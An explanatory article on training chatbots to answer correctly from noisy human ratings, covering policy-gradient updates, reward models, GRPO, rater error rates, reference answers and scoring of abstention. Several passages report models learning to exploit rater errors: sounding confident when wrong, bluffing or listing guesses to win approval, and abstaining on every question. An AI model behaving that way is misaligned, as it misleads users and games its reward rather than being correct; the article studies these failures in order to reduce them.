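# Training chatbots to be correct with noisy human ratings

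## How human ratings become a training signal

In reinforcement learning from human ratings, people rate a chatbot's replies and an algorithm makes highly rated replies more probable. People can rate replies for almost any quality, such as politeness, usefulness or style. If they rate correctness, the method can in principle teach a chatbot to answer questions correctly. But raters make mistakes, and the algorithm has no other information about which replies are correct. Some mistakes cancel out over many ratings, but others affect what the chatbot learns, and much of the difficulty of the method is in distinguishing these two kinds of mistake.

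The method is a form of reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which became widely known with ChatGPT. In the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Lambert (2025) describes RLHF as one of several kinds of training that follow a language model's first training on large amounts of text. In Lambert's account, it mostly shapes style and other qualities that are hard to measure. For mathematics and other subjects where a program can check the answer, developers now use a verifier, which scores each reply automatically. Training on human ratings of correctness also aims for correct answers, but people judge the replies, as in other forms of RLHF. It is used for questions that no program can check, and its weakness is that people can be wrong about them.

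### The policy-gradient update

A language model writes a reply one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and at each step it gives every possible next token a probability. The probability of a whole reply is the product of the probabilities of its tokens. In reinforcement learning, the chatbot is called a policy, meaning a rule that gives each possible reply a probability, and π(y | x) is the probability of reply y to question x. These probabilities depend on the model's parameters, the adjustable numbers inside it, which are together written as θ.

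Training repeats a short loop. The chatbot produces a reply, with some randomness, so that it does not always give the same one. The reply gets a reward r, which in the simplest case is one person's rating: 1 for "correct", 0 for "wrong". Then the algorithm adjusts the parameters:

θ ← θ + α · (r − b) · ∇ log π(y | x)

The last factor, the gradient, is the direction to move the parameters in so that this reply becomes more probable. The number α is a small step size, and the baseline b is a typical reward. The difference r − b is called the advantage. The step makes the reply more probable if the advantage is positive and less probable if it is negative. This is the policy-gradient update, and nearly every algorithm in the field is a variation on it.

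A baseline can make learning less noisy without changing the average step. In a toy case, the chatbot knows only two replies to a question, a correct one that it gives with probability 0.4 and a wrong one that it gives with probability 0.6. A single parameter, θ, sets the probability of the correct reply, which is 1/(1 + e^−θ). Without a baseline, a correct reply with reward 1 raises θ by 0.6α and a wrong reply with reward 0 leaves it unchanged, so the average step is 0.24α. With a baseline of 0.4, the chatbot's average reward, a correct reply raises θ by 0.36α. A wrong reply also raises it, by 0.16α, because making the wrong reply less likely makes the correct one more likely. The average step is still 0.24α, but the variance of the steps is a ninth as large. Lambert explains that any baseline that does not depend on the reply leaves the average step unchanged.

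The formula has no term for whether a reply is actually correct. If the rater in the toy case calls the wrong reply correct, r is 1 and the update lowers θ by 0.24α, which makes the wrong reply more probable.

### Reward models and group-relative training

Training requires more replies than people can rate. *DeepSeekMath* (2024), a paper on a language model for mathematics, used about 144,000 questions and sampled 64 replies to each, so a single pass through the questions would produce about 9.2 million replies. Developers usually collect a limited number of ratings instead and train a second model, called the reward model, to predict them. Its predictions then serve as the reward.

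*Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Casper, Davies et al., 2023) describes the procedure formally. First, people give feedback on examples of the chatbot's output. The feedback is a function f(H, x, ε) of the human H, the example x and a random noise term ε. Next, developers fit the reward model to match this feedback as closely as possible. Finally, the algorithm adjusts the chatbot to raise the predicted reward, usually with a penalty that grows as the chatbot drifts from its starting point.

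In most RLHF the feedback is a comparison: the rater sees two replies and picks the better one. Verdicts of "correct" and "wrong" suit a different design, which Lambert discusses under the name of outcome reward model. It takes each reply separately and outputs a probability p that the reply is correct. During its training, each reply in the data carries a label z, either 1 or 0, and the training reduces the loss

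−[z · log p + (1 − z) · log(1 − p)]

which is small when p is near the label and grows without limit as p approaches the opposite value. The labels often come from a verifier, but human ratings can take their place, and then the meaning of p changes. Suppose that of all the ratings people give to replies of a certain sort, 70 percent are "correct". The prediction with the lowest average loss is 0.7, whether or not replies of that sort are in fact correct. What the reward model estimates is therefore approval, the share of replies that raters call correct. It can smooth over the carelessness of individual raters, since it pools many ratings, but a mistake that most raters make is to the reward model simply part of the pattern.

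The other later arrangement concerns the baseline. Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), an algorithm that many early RLHF systems used, relies on yet another model to predict the baseline at every token, and *DeepSeekMath* notes that this model is typically about as large as the chatbot itself, with a matching cost in memory and computing. The paper's alternative, Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), does without it. The chatbot answers the same question several times, and the average reward of the group becomes the baseline:

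normalised reward = (r − average of the group) / (standard deviation of the group)

Every token in a reply then gets that reply's normalised reward. If one of five replies has reward 1 and the others have 0, the average is 0.2 and the standard deviation is 0.4, so the successful reply gets +2 and each of the others gets −0.5. If all five have the same reward, every difference from the average is zero and the chatbot learns nothing from that question. *Smaller Models are Natural Explorers for Policy-Level Diversity in GRPO* (2026) starts from the problem that when the sampled replies are too alike, the signal vanishes and learning stalls.

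Dividing by the standard deviation gives extra weight to questions on which nearly all the replies have the same reward. Lambert reports a proposal to drop the division for this reason, and a counterargument that these may be the hardest questions, where the chatbot has most to learn from a rare success. But when raters make mistakes, the extra weight can also go to an error. If only one reply in a group of 64 has reward 1, its normalised reward is about +7.9, whether it is the one success on a hard question or a failure that a rater misjudged.

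### Error rates and kinds of error

Raters can reject correct replies or approve wrong ones, and it helps to track the two errors separately. Suppose a chatbot gives 100 replies, 60 correct and 40 wrong, and one person rates each reply.

| | Rated "correct" | Rated "wrong" | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct replies | 54 | 6 | 60 |
| Wrong replies | 10 | 30 | 40 |
| Total | 64 | 36 | 100 |

The false positive rate, e0, is the share of wrong replies that raters call correct: 10 out of 40, or 0.25. The false negative rate, e1, is the share of correct replies that raters call wrong: 6 out of 60, or 0.10. Approval is 64 percent, although only 60 percent of the replies are correct. In general, if a share c of the replies is correct,

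approval = c · (1 − e1) + (1 − c) · e0

The overall error rate, here 16 percent, doesn't show how many mistakes were wrong replies approved and how many were correct replies rejected. More lenient raters could also make 16 mistakes, all by approving wrong replies. Their e0 would be 0.40 and their e1 zero, and they would approve 76 percent of the same chatbot's replies.

The two rates measure how often raters err, but not whether the same errors would happen again. A tired rater might misread a reply and click "wrong" by accident. If that rater or someone else rated the reply again, the rating would probably be right. Errors like this, which occur at random each time someone rates a reply, are called independent errors, and they average out with enough ratings. Casper and colleagues attribute many of them to limited time, waning attention and payment per item, which rewards haste.

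Now suppose that raters check answers against a stored list, and the list repeats the common misconception that people use 10 percent of their brains. Every rater who follows the list will mark the true answer wrong, and using more raters or more careful ones won't fix this. This is a persistent error, meaning that it recurs whenever the same question comes up. A chatbot trained on these ratings will learn the wrong answer to that question, but the harm is at least limited to it.

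Predictable rating errors depend on features of the reply that a chatbot can learn to produce, such as a confident tone, the standard example. Casper and colleagues point out that language models can sound sure of themselves when they are wrong, which can lead people to rate them more favourably. If raters approve wrong replies more often when they sound confident, training rewards confidence on every question, including those no rater has seen, and makes confident replies more probable whether or not they are right.

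In the formal account above, the noise term ε covers independent errors. The other two kinds are part of the function f, so averaging does not remove them.

### An early case: restaurant chatbots and crowd workers

*Batch Policy Gradient Methods for Improving Neural Conversation Models* (Kandasamy, Bachrach and colleagues, 2017) was an early attempt to train chatbots on noisy human ratings. Its bots were recurrent neural networks, an older and much smaller type of language model than today's chatbots use. The data came from an online service where human agents recommended restaurants to customers. Bots that simply imitated the agents tended to ask stock questions about budget and group size, sometimes after the customer had already answered them. The researchers intended to correct this with human ratings, but these were expensive and, as they wrote, "invariably noisy due to human error and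 subjectivity".

The team trained five bots by imitation on 6,000 conversations and had them produce replies in 1,216 others. For each reply, three workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks, read the conversation and rated the reply 0, 1 or 2. The mean of their ratings was the reward. Two more bots, Bot-1 and Bot-2, also began by imitation and then learned from this fixed set of rated replies.

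Those two bots had not written the replies they learned from, and no one would rate new ones during training. The plain policy-gradient update assumes the opposite, that the chatbot learns from its own fresh output. The researchers' batch policy gradient adapts the update to old data. It treats each word as a separate choice and, for the word w at position t, makes the step

θ ← θ + α · ρₜ · (Rₜ − V(sₜ)) · ∇ log π(wₜ | sₜ)

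where sₜ is the conversation so far together with the earlier words of the reply. Apart from the step size and the gradient, which are as before, it has three ingredients.

The importance weight ρₜ is the probability the learning bot gives the word, divided by the probability the word had under the bots that produced the data. If the old bots chose a word with probability 0.2 and the learning bot would choose it with probability 0.05, the weight is 0.25. If the reply got a low rating, there is little need to make the word even less likely, because the learning bot already seldom uses it. The ratio can become very large when the old probability is tiny, so the researchers capped the combined multiplier in front of the gradient at 5. PPO uses a similar ratio and, as Lambert describes, limits its influence once the new policy has moved too far from the one that produced the replies.

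The baseline V(sₜ) is an estimate of the expected reward from that point in the conversation. For Bot-2, it was a constant equal to the mean reward in the data. For Bot-1, the researchers trained an estimator on the network's internal state. It did not need to be accurate because its purpose was to reduce the variance of the steps.

The λ-return Rₜ takes the place of the raw reward. The algorithm computes it backwards from the end of the reply, where it equals the reward r that the raters gave:

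Rₜ = (1 − λ) · V(sₜ₊₁) + λ · ρₜ · Rₜ₊₁

With λ equal to 1, the estimate V drops out and the actual reward, adjusted by the importance weights, passes back to every word. With a smaller λ, each step backwards mixes in some of the estimate. For example, if a reply has a reward of 2, a constant V of 0.9 and importance weights of 1, every word has an advantage of 1.1 at λ = 1. At λ = 0.5, the last word has an advantage of 0.55, the word before it has 0.275, and the advantage keeps halving with each earlier word.

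Kandasamy and colleagues recommend λ = 1 when rewards are exact and a value below 1 when they are noisy. A single reward may be a fluke because it comes from only three hurried workers, whereas V draws on many rewards, so relying partly on V makes the steps less erratic. However, early words then get little credit for how the reply turned out. The benefit also depends on V. If V is a constant, the mixing shrinks signal and noise together for any given word, and it mostly reduces swings in the product of importance weights, which can vary widely over a long reply.

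The team first tested the method on an artificial task with known noise. A bot had to repeat the words of a sentence while leaving out certain forbidden words. The reward was the average of five weighted coin flips, with the chance of heads equal to the quality of the output. An output of quality 0.74 would receive 0.74 on average, but any single reward would typically be off by about 0.2. The noise therefore consisted only of independent errors. When trained on 500 rewarded examples, the method did worse without the importance weight. Setting λ below 1 improved the results, but setting it too low hurt them.

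The results of the restaurant test were harder to interpret. The researchers took 500 new conversations, with more than 3,500 points at which a reply was due, and collected replies from each bot before and after it was trained on the rewards. The same worker rated both versions, so that a strict worker would be strict with both. This gave 16,808 pairs of ratings for each bot.

| | Mean rating before | Mean rating after | p, paired t-test | p, Wilcoxon test |
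|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bot-1 | 0.8951 | 0.9052 | 0.10296 | 0.07930 |
| Bot-2 | 0.7009 | 0.7317 | 0.00007 | 0.00017 |

The p-value is the probability of a difference at least this large if the training had made no difference. Both tests compare the paired ratings, the first through their average difference and the second through the ranks of the differences. Bot-2 improved clearly on both tests. Kandasamy and colleagues found Bot-1's improvement significant only on the Wilcoxon test, and only at the 10 percent level, not the more usual 5 percent. Both gains were small, about one point per hundred ratings for Bot-1 and three for Bot-2, on a scale where each rating can be worth two points. The p-values may also be somewhat too low, because the 16,808 pairs cover only some 3,500 replies. Each reply had nearly five raters on average, and ratings of the same reply are not independent evidence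 about the bot.

The researchers blamed Bot-1's result on noise in the workers' ratings and expected more ratings to resolve it. More ratings would average out independent errors but not errors the workers shared, and the published examples may include some shared errors. When a customer asked for Mexican food, the trained Bot-2 or its sibling (it is unclear from the examples which) suggested "Diva Indian Bistro" and said it served Mexican food. The workers gave this reply 1.67 out of 2, though the researchers themselves note that the name suggests otherwise. When another customer asked whether a restaurant allowed smoking, the trained bot answered "No." and got 1.5, though a worker could not have told from the printed conversation whether that was true.

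The workers were not necessarily mistaken under the instructions they had. A reply deserved a 2 if it was coherent, suited the conversation and moved it forward, and a 0 if it was either incoherent or both inappropriate and unhelpful. The ratings therefore measured suitability, which is broader than truth, so a false reply that answers the customer's question smoothly can deserve a higher rating than a true one that ignores it. The experiment is evidence that noisy ratings can make a chatbot's replies more suitable, but it provides no evidence about whether the replies became more accurate.

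### Rewarding judgements of truth

Four years later, in *Truthful AI*, Evans, Cotton-Barratt and colleagues (2021) proposed using the same kind of training to reward truth directly. They were worried that if the reward is a sale, a click or a donation, and false statements sometimes bring these about, training will select for such statements, possibly without the chatbot's owner intending or noticing it. Ordinary users are a weak safeguard, because it takes longer to judge whether a statement is true than whether it is witty or appealing.

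As a remedy, Evans and colleagues proposed basing the reward on people's careful evaluations of whether each statement is true or false, using clear criteria such as scientific accuracy. If this feedback reliably penalised falsehoods, the system might learn to be truthful. In some respects it might do better than people, for instance at qualifying uncertain claims or pointing out flaws in its own evidence. They also suggested combining these slow judgements with quick and plentiful ones, such as whether a reader chooses to share an article.

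The proposal depends on people judging statements reliably, and Evans and colleagues warned that they may not. A person may label a false statement true or merely uncertain, either out of malice or because the statement is complex and hard to evaluate. Adding more judges would help only in part. If the judges are independent, many of their individual biases should cancel out when their verdicts are combined, but errors common to all of them would remain. Evans and colleagues made this argument about groups of AI systems that might one day take over some of the judging, but it also applies to people.

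Difficulty is probably the more serious of the two causes, since it affects even well-meaning raters. Casper and colleagues cite a 2022 experiment by Saunders and colleagues in which people had unlimited time to check summaries written by a language model but still missed more than half of the critical errors.

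## Deciding what counts as a correct reply

A rater can be wrong about whether a reply is correct only if something other than the rating determines correctness. Developers therefore have to define "correct" before they collect ratings. They can count a reply as correct if it is true by a stated standard of evidence, if it matches an answer in a reference set (a stored list of accepted answers), or if a reference group (a chosen set of people) accepts it after careful thought.

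These definitions can disagree even about a simple question. In *TruthfulQA*, Lin, Hilton and Evans (2021) asked versions of GPT-3, an early OpenAI language model, what happens if you smash a mirror. The largest version answered that you will have seven years of bad luck, and a smaller one that the mirror will shatter into a million pieces. Judged by the evidence, the first answer is false and the second is exaggerated but roughly right. Both would count as wrong if the only reference answer were "You may cut yourself", but a group of superstitious people might accept both.

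Evidence comes closest to what most people mean by "correct", but someone has to weigh it, which is slow and can go wrong. Reference sets make judging fast and repeatable, but using them means rejecting any correct answer missing from the list and passing on any mistake in it. A reference group can judge a reply to any question, but its members may share a misconception, and other people might have reached a different verdict. In practice, developers combine the three. TruthfulQA has a standard of evidence and a reference set, and relies on its authors' own judgments of all the models' answers.

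### Two standards of truth

TruthfulQA is a test of 817 questions that some people answer wrongly because of a misconception. It counts a claim as true only if the claim is literally true of the real world. For example, it counts "Libras have friendly personalities" as false because the claim holds only within astrology. This standard is close to that of a scientific article or Wikipedia, and most claims that meet it are supported by reliable public evidence.

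A reply is truthful if it asserts nothing false, so "I don't know" counts as truthful, as does a true remark unrelated to the question. Because a chatbot that always said "No comment" would be truthful, Lin and colleagues separately score whether a reply is informative, meaning that it reduces the uncertainty raised by the question. They also had a graduate student answer 250 of the questions using the web. The student's answers were truthful on 94 percent of the questions, and both truthful and informative on 87 percent.

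Evans and colleagues suggest a more forgiving standard in *Truthful AI*. They want AI systems to avoid "negligent falsehoods", which are statements that are unacceptably likely to be false and that the system could feasibly have recognised as such. The acceptable likelihood depends on the setting and the wording. A claim that is more likely true than false can still fail if it is worded much too confidently.

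Judges could decide whether a falsehood was negligent by comparing it with what similar AI systems say in the same situation. Evans and colleagues give the example of a system that sells hats and claims the hats block almost all ultraviolet light, when they block only one band of it, UVB. If nearly all comparable systems would have said something more accurate, or said that they didn't know, the claim was negligent. Alternatively, judges could give each statement an accuracy score between 0 and 1 and train benchmark AI systems to predict these scores. A statement would be negligent if both the judges and the benchmark systems scored it below some threshold.

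The two standards give different verdicts when a chatbot could not have known its reply was false. Suppose a museum changes its opening hours overnight without announcing it, and the next morning a chatbot repeats the old hours from the museum's website. The reply is false, so it fails TruthfulQA's standard, but it isn't negligent. The negligence standard seems fairer for assigning blame, but it has a drawback as a training target. What counts as negligent changes as AI systems improve, so a label that was right one year may be wrong the next. Neither standard penalizes a lucky guess, because both apply only to false statements.

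Developers must also decide how much text a single verdict covers. Evans and colleagues would split a statement into its separate claims and judge each one in context. With one rating per reply, the simplest rule is to mark the whole reply wrong if it contains any falsehood, but this penalizes long replies. If a reply contains 20 claims, each with an independent 98 percent chance of being true, the chance that all are true is 0.98²⁰, or about 67 percent, so a chatbot could raise its score just by making fewer claims.

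### Truth and credibility

Judges can compare a reply only with what they believe after looking into the matter, not with the truth itself. Critics of truthfulness standards conclude that any such standard in practice requires replies to be credible to the judges. Credible and true replies differ only when the judges are wrong, and training then favours the reply they believe. The critics worry most about falsehoods that nearly everyone cherishes, because a company or committee that ruled against one would face a public outcry. They add that users may trust a chatbot more if it is called "truthful" than if it is called "credible".

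Evans and colleagues accept much of this. They write that every mechanism for judging truth will make errors, and that political interests could capture one by appointing sympathetic judges, whose early rulings might then become precedent. They would treat many rulings as provisional and keep re-examining them. They would also let AI systems express almost any view with suitable caveats. A system could even say that the Earth seems flat, if it added that almost every scientist disagrees.

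Caveats help only up to a point. If a chatbot that clearly shows extensive knowledge of medicine says it has "no idea" whether a certain drug works, many readers will infer that the drug doesn't work. People also disagree about which topics are controversial enough to need a caveat.

A better answer to the critics is that judges who accept a credible but false reply have made a rating error, and such errors can be found. Defining "correct" as "true" allows a new experiment or a better-informed judge to show that a verdict was mistaken. If "correct" meant "accepted by the judges", the judges could never be wrong and there would be no reason to check them. Many of the questions people ask chatbots are also uncontroversial, and a careful judge will usually be right about those. The objection still holds for questions where nobody can check the judges.

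### How reference sets fail

A reference set saves judges from researching each reply. But if the set is incomplete, even a flawless comparison can mark correct replies wrong. For example, Pretoria, Cape Town and Bloemfontein are all correct answers to "What is the capital of South Africa?", because the country has a capital for each of its three branches of government. Suppose a chatbot gives 100 replies to this question, of which 60 are correct. Of these, 42 name Pretoria, 12 name Cape Town, 3 name Bloemfontein and 3 name all three cities. The 40 wrong replies mostly name Johannesburg or Durban.

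If the reference set contains only "Pretoria", a perfect matcher accepts 42 of the 60 correct replies. It accepts that answer in any wording and rejects everything else, including the 18 correct replies that give answers missing from the set, so the false negative rate, e1, is 0.30. A developer can lower e1 by adding answers to the set or matching more loosely.

| Stored answers | What the matcher accepts | Correct replies accepted (of 60) | Wrong replies accepted (of 40) | e1 | e0 |
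|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pretoria | The stored answer in any wording | 42 | 0 | 0.30 | 0 |
| Pretoria, Cape Town | Either stored answer in any wording | 54 | 0 | 0.10 | 0 |
| Each of the three cities | Any stored answer in any wording | 57 | 0 | 0.05 | 0 |
| Each city, and all three together | Any stored answer in any wording | 60 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Pretoria | Any reply containing the word "Pretoria" | 45 | 6 | 0.25 | 0.15 |
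| Pretoria | Any large South African city | 60 | 36 | 0 | 0.90 |

Adding correct answers lowers e1 and leaves the false positive rate, e0, at zero. The first addition helps most because it covers the most common missing answer. Looser matching also lowers e1, but it raises e0. A search for the word "Pretoria" accepts replies that name all three capitals, but also wrong ones such as "Johannesburg, not Pretoria". A similarity measure loose enough to match any large South African city accepts every correct reply and nearly every wrong one.

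Errors from loose matching are more dangerous for training than errors from storing only one answer. If the stored answer is "Pretoria" and the matcher is perfect, the chatbot can still earn its reward by giving that correct answer. But a word search also rewards it for listing as many cities as it can, and listing guesses works on other questions too.

Real matchers also miss equivalent wordings. *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance* (Moon, 2026), a study of small open language models, compared automatic graders with carefully checked labels on 240 replies to short factual questions. A program that looked for any of the listed names for the answer, and for set phrases of abstention, agreed with the labels on 83.8 percent of replies. A language model grader agreed on 97.1 percent. Moon also checked 60 replies on which the two graders disagreed. The language model was right on 52 and the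 program on 6.

Language models used as graders recognise paraphrases much better than a word search does, but they can be fooled in ways that a word search can't. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) warn in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* that such graders may sometimes score a wrong bluff as correct.

Some stored answers become outdated. The number of known moons of Saturn changes whenever astronomers confirm another, so a chatbot that gives the current number will be marked wrong if the stored answer is old. Putting a date in the question ("How many moons of Saturn were known at the end of 2020?") keeps the stored answer correct, but it also trains the chatbot to answer a different question.

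Ambiguous questions are harder to fix. Evans and colleagues discuss the claim that Mount Everest is the biggest mountain in the world, which is true of its height but not of its volume. They propose weighting each interpretation by how likely a listener is to adopt it. If 90 percent of listeners would think of height, the claim scores 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 0 = 0.9. A list of right answers can't record a partial score like this. Sometimes even the weights can't be determined, because the meaning depends on something outside the text. Kalai and colleagues imagine a user who asks about phones, meaning landlines, and gets a reply about mobile phones. Someone who reads only the question and the reply can't tell that anything went wrong.

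Finally, the stored answer may be false, like the claim that people use 10 percent of their brains. All these failures are persistent errors, so adding raters won't fix them. Developers can correct a list after raters or users dispute it, but only if they hear about the disputes.

### Scoring by likeness to good and bad examples

A remark in conversation can have countless good replies, so no list of them could be complete. One solution is to store bad replies as well and score a new reply by which examples it resembles. TruthfulQA includes a simple version of this, with a set of true and a set of false reference answers for each question. An automatic score is the reply's similarity to the nearest true answer minus its similarity to the nearest false one.

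Sugiyama, Meguro and Higashinaka, in *Automatic Evaluation of Chat-oriented Dialogue Systems using Large-scale Multi-references*, took this much further for Japanese small talk. They chose ten remarks and gathered 100 replies to each, 70 from human writers and 30 from existing chatbots. To get bad replies that were still grammatical, they hid 30 or 60 percent of the remark's words from some writers, who had to guess what they were answering.

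Two judges then compared the replies to each remark in pairs, 4,950 per remark, and picked the more natural reply each time. A reply's score was the share of comparisons it won. For a remark complaining about crowds at Disneyland, a reply about how insane it is when everyone starts running as the gates open scored 0.96. The reply "I'm surprised that anyone would have such a pet", from a writer who had seen less than half of the remark, scored 0.01.

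The simplest way to use these scores for a new reply T is to find the M references most similar to it and compute

score(T) = (1/M) · Σ eₘ · s(T, Rₘ)

where eₘ is the human score of reference Rₘ and s is its similarity to T. Suppose M is 3, the similarities are 0.8, 0.5 and 0.2, and the human scores are 0.9, 0.8 and 0.1. The new reply then gets (0.72 + 0.40 + 0.02)/3 = 0.38. The sum is divided by the number of references and not by the total similarity, so a reply that resembles none of them scores near zero. In an earlier method with 15 references, Sugiyama and colleagues suspect, such a reply came out as neutral, which may be why that method tracked human judgement so poorly on single sentences.

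Their best method fitted a separate statistical model for each remark to predict the human score from a reply's similarity to each reference. Its scores correlated at 0.514 with a human judge's, where 1 would be perfect agreement. The best method that used only good references reached 0.399, and the two human judges' scores correlated at 0.783 with each other. When the researchers averaged the scores of ten replies from the same source, such as one of the chatbots, the correlation rose to 0.772. Averages like these are useful for comparing chatbots, but reinforcement learning rewards each reply separately, so 0.514 is the relevant figure.

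The method has a more basic problem with correctness. The judges rated naturalness, and the best similarity measure counted the word changes needed to turn one sentence into another. Sugiyama and colleagues found that replies with good grammar and the wrong content scored too high. "Coughing can stop a heart attack" and "Coughing cannot stop a heart attack" differ by one word, so such a measure treats them as nearly the same.

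Reference answers can work better as training data for a judge. Lin and colleagues trained a version of GPT-3 on about 22,000 answers to their questions, each labelled true or false. Its predictions matched the human verdict for 90 to 96 percent of answers from model families left out of its training data. But that data covered all the questions, and the researchers did not intend the judge to be used on new ones.

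### Choosing a reference group

Informed people disagree on some questions without either side making an obvious mistake. Evans and colleagues give the example of how minimum wage laws affect unemployment. A developer who asks a group of people to settle such a question has to choose whom to ask, and that choice may determine the answer.

Cultural consensus theory, a statistical method from anthropology, can show when this is happening. Romney, Weller and Batchelder introduced it in 1986 for questionnaires that have no answer key. People who know their culture well should tend to give the same answers, so the pattern of agreement can reveal the likely key and how well each person knows it. Carpenter (2023), in *Large language model alignment “bias” and cultural consensus theory*, compares the theory with a model that Dawid and Skene published in 1979, which infers a single true answer from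 raters of varying accuracy. According to Carpenter, cultural consensus theory also allows for more than one consensus.

Suppose seven cooks and three botanists are asked whether tomatoes, cucumbers, pumpkins, aubergines and carrots are fruits. The cooks say none of them are, and the botanists say all but carrots are. A model with a single consensus would treat the majority's answers as correct and estimate the botanists' accuracy at 20%, below the 50% expected from random guessing. With seven botanists and three cooks, the model's answer would change for every food except carrots.

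The three botanists agree with one another on every food, which careless raters would not do. A model with two consensuses would therefore infer two answer keys and ten competent raters.

The theory can show that there are two groups, but not which one a chatbot should follow. It also can't distinguish knowledge from a shared misconception, since three people who had learned the same errors from a book would agree as consistently as three botanists. Carpenter points out that OpenAI's stated aims of making its chatbot truthful and harmless involve subjective judgement, and that the company had to adopt some point of view, deliberately or not.

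Sometimes a developer can avoid taking sides by defining "correct" as what both groups would accept. "A tomato is a fruit to a botanist and a vegetable to a cook" should satisfy all ten raters. Evans and colleagues suggest something similar for questions that judges cannot settle. They would penalise a flat statement that a high minimum wage does not reduce employment, but accept a tentative one that mentions the disagreement. The raters then have to judge how confident a reply sounds, and they may agree on that more easily than on the economics.

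### Credit for "I don't know"

The reply "I don't know" is neither right nor wrong. If it counts as truthful, as in TruthfulQA, a chatbot can get full marks by never answering. If it counts as wrong, a chatbot does better by always guessing.

Most tests of language models have the second problem. Kalai and colleagues examined ten influential ones and found that nine gave no credit for "I don't know". The tenth gave partial credit, but under its scoring guide an admission of ignorance might still rank below a fair reply containing made-up facts. They compare language models to students taking an exam where a blank earns nothing. Guessing is the better strategy because abstaining always scores 0, while at least one possible answer has some chance of scoring 1. Kalai and colleagues argue that the tests help confident falsehoods persist, because developers use the scores to choose among models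 and methods. A training reward of 1 for "correct" and 0 for everything else creates the same incentive directly.

The remedy is to make wrong answers cost something. Let a right answer earn 1, an abstention 0 and a wrong answer −c. If the chatbot's best answer has probability p of being right, the expected reward for giving it is

p · 1 + (1 − p) · (−c) = p − c(1 − p)

Answering beats abstaining when this is greater than 0, so when p(1 + c) > c, which means

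p > c/(1 + c)

If the penalty c for a wrong answer is 0, any guess is worth making. With c = 1, the chatbot should answer only if it is more than 50 percent likely to be right, with c = 3 more than 75 percent, and with c = 9 more than 90 percent. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026) note in a later paper, *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, that scoring an abstention c/(1 + c) and a wrong answer 0 creates the same incentive. They also stress that the right penalty depends on the use, since inventing the meaning of an acronym does less harm than inventing the load limit of a lift.

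Suppose that in group-relative training (GRPO), one of five replies to a question is right, two are wrong and two are "I don't know". If only the right answer is rewarded, its normalised reward is +2 and the other replies get −0.5 each, as in the earlier example, so the chatbot becomes less likely to admit ignorance. With c = 1, the average reward is −0.2, and the normalised rewards are about +1.6 for the right answer, −1.1 for each wrong one and +0.3 for each "I don't know". The chatbot then becomes more likely to admit ignorance, though a right answer still gets a larger reward.

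The choice of score can also determine whether a useful method looks like an improvement. Kalai and colleagues gave 4,326 factual questions to four leading models of late 2025, then tested a simple safeguard in which the model answers twice and abstains if the answers are inconsistent. With OpenAI's GPT-5, the safeguard lowered accuracy from 49 to 42 percent, but with a penalty of 1 for each error, the score rose from 0.05 to 0.28. These figures imply that wrong answers fell from about 44 to 14 percent of the total.

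Telling a model about the penalty is not enough to make it choose well when to answer. The four models abstained more often when the instructions set a higher threshold, but at thresholds equivalent to penalties of 3 and 9 they all scored below zero, which is worse than never answering. Moon found an even weaker response to the threshold in 12 versions of small open models, which reacted mainly to the wording of the instructions. At a threshold of 75 percent, adding a line that limited the reply to an answer or "I abstain" raised the average abstention rate from 20 to 91 percent. With that line in place, raising the threshold from 50 to 90 percent made almost no difference.

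Models may nonetheless have a threshold of their own. In *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026), Gemma 27B tended to abstain when its confidence fell below about 39 percent, although nobody had given it a threshold. By the formula above, that would be the best policy if the penalty for a wrong answer were about 0.63.

Training with a penalty may change behaviour more than instructions do, but it has its own risks. Moon reviews an earlier case in which a model trained by reinforcement learning with an option to abstain ended up abstaining every time. GRPO would do little to undo this, since every reply in a group would have the same reward.

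The formula also assumes that the judge is always right. If raters err at rates e0 and e1, what matters to the chatbot is the chance of approval, and answering pays when

p > (c/(1 + c) − e0) / (1 − e0 − e1)

provided that e0 and e1 add up to less than 1. Take the raters from the earlier example, with e0 = 0.25 and e1 = 0.10. With c = 1, the threshold falls from 50 to about 38 percent, so the chatbot learns to guess more than the developer intended. With c = 3 it rises slightly, from 75 to 77 percent. And with c below one third, answering pays even when the chatbot has no chance of being right, because raters approve enough wrong answers to make up for the penalty.

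## Designing the rating task

Once developers have defined "correct", they have to turn the definition into a task that a person can do in a few minutes. The task's design affects how often raters make mistakes and whether different raters make the same ones.

### Who rates

Crowd workers are the cheapest paid raters. In *Human-AI Complementarity*, Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025) measured how well these workers check facts. They compared the workers' verdicts on 1,918 sentences from Google's Gemini chatbot with reference verdicts from more careful raters. Single ratings were right 75.1 percent of the time. With an average of five or six workers per sentence, the majority verdict was right for 80.6 percent of the sentences. If every sentence had been equally hard and all errors independent, the majority verdict of five such workers would have been right about 90 percent of the time. The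 shortfall suggests that the workers tended to misjudge the same sentences.

Specialists should make fewer errors from ignorance, but they are scarce and expensive. In *Evaluating LLMs at Detecting Errors in LLM Responses* (Kamoi, Das and colleagues, 2024), 14 university teachers and graduate students labeled 900 replies. This took 90 hours, or six minutes per reply, although the tasks needed only school mathematics and the kind of knowledge found in Wikipedia.

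Raters' expertise also has to match the question. In *EduPanel* (Dong, Lin and Lee, 2026), 12 people with teaching experience rated teaching videos. One video placed the copying of DNA in the wrong phase of cell division. All 12 accepted the explanation as essentially correct, though one commented that they did not know enough to judge it. More raters from the same pool would probably have missed the mistake too.

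Users of a deployed chatbot give feedback for free and in huge quantities, by pressing a button or carrying on the conversation. Sometimes they know things that no paid rater could, such as whether a suggested repair worked. But people usually ask a question because they don't know the answer, so at first they can judge whether they like the reply but not whether it is correct.

In *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, Han, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained a Meta chatbot on the heart emoji that users can attach to a message. Only about 0.1 percent of messages get one. They labelled those messages 1 and the rest 0, so a correct reply without a heart counted the same as a wrong one. Hearts were most common in emotional conversations, recommendations and personal writing, and users often gave them when saying goodbye.

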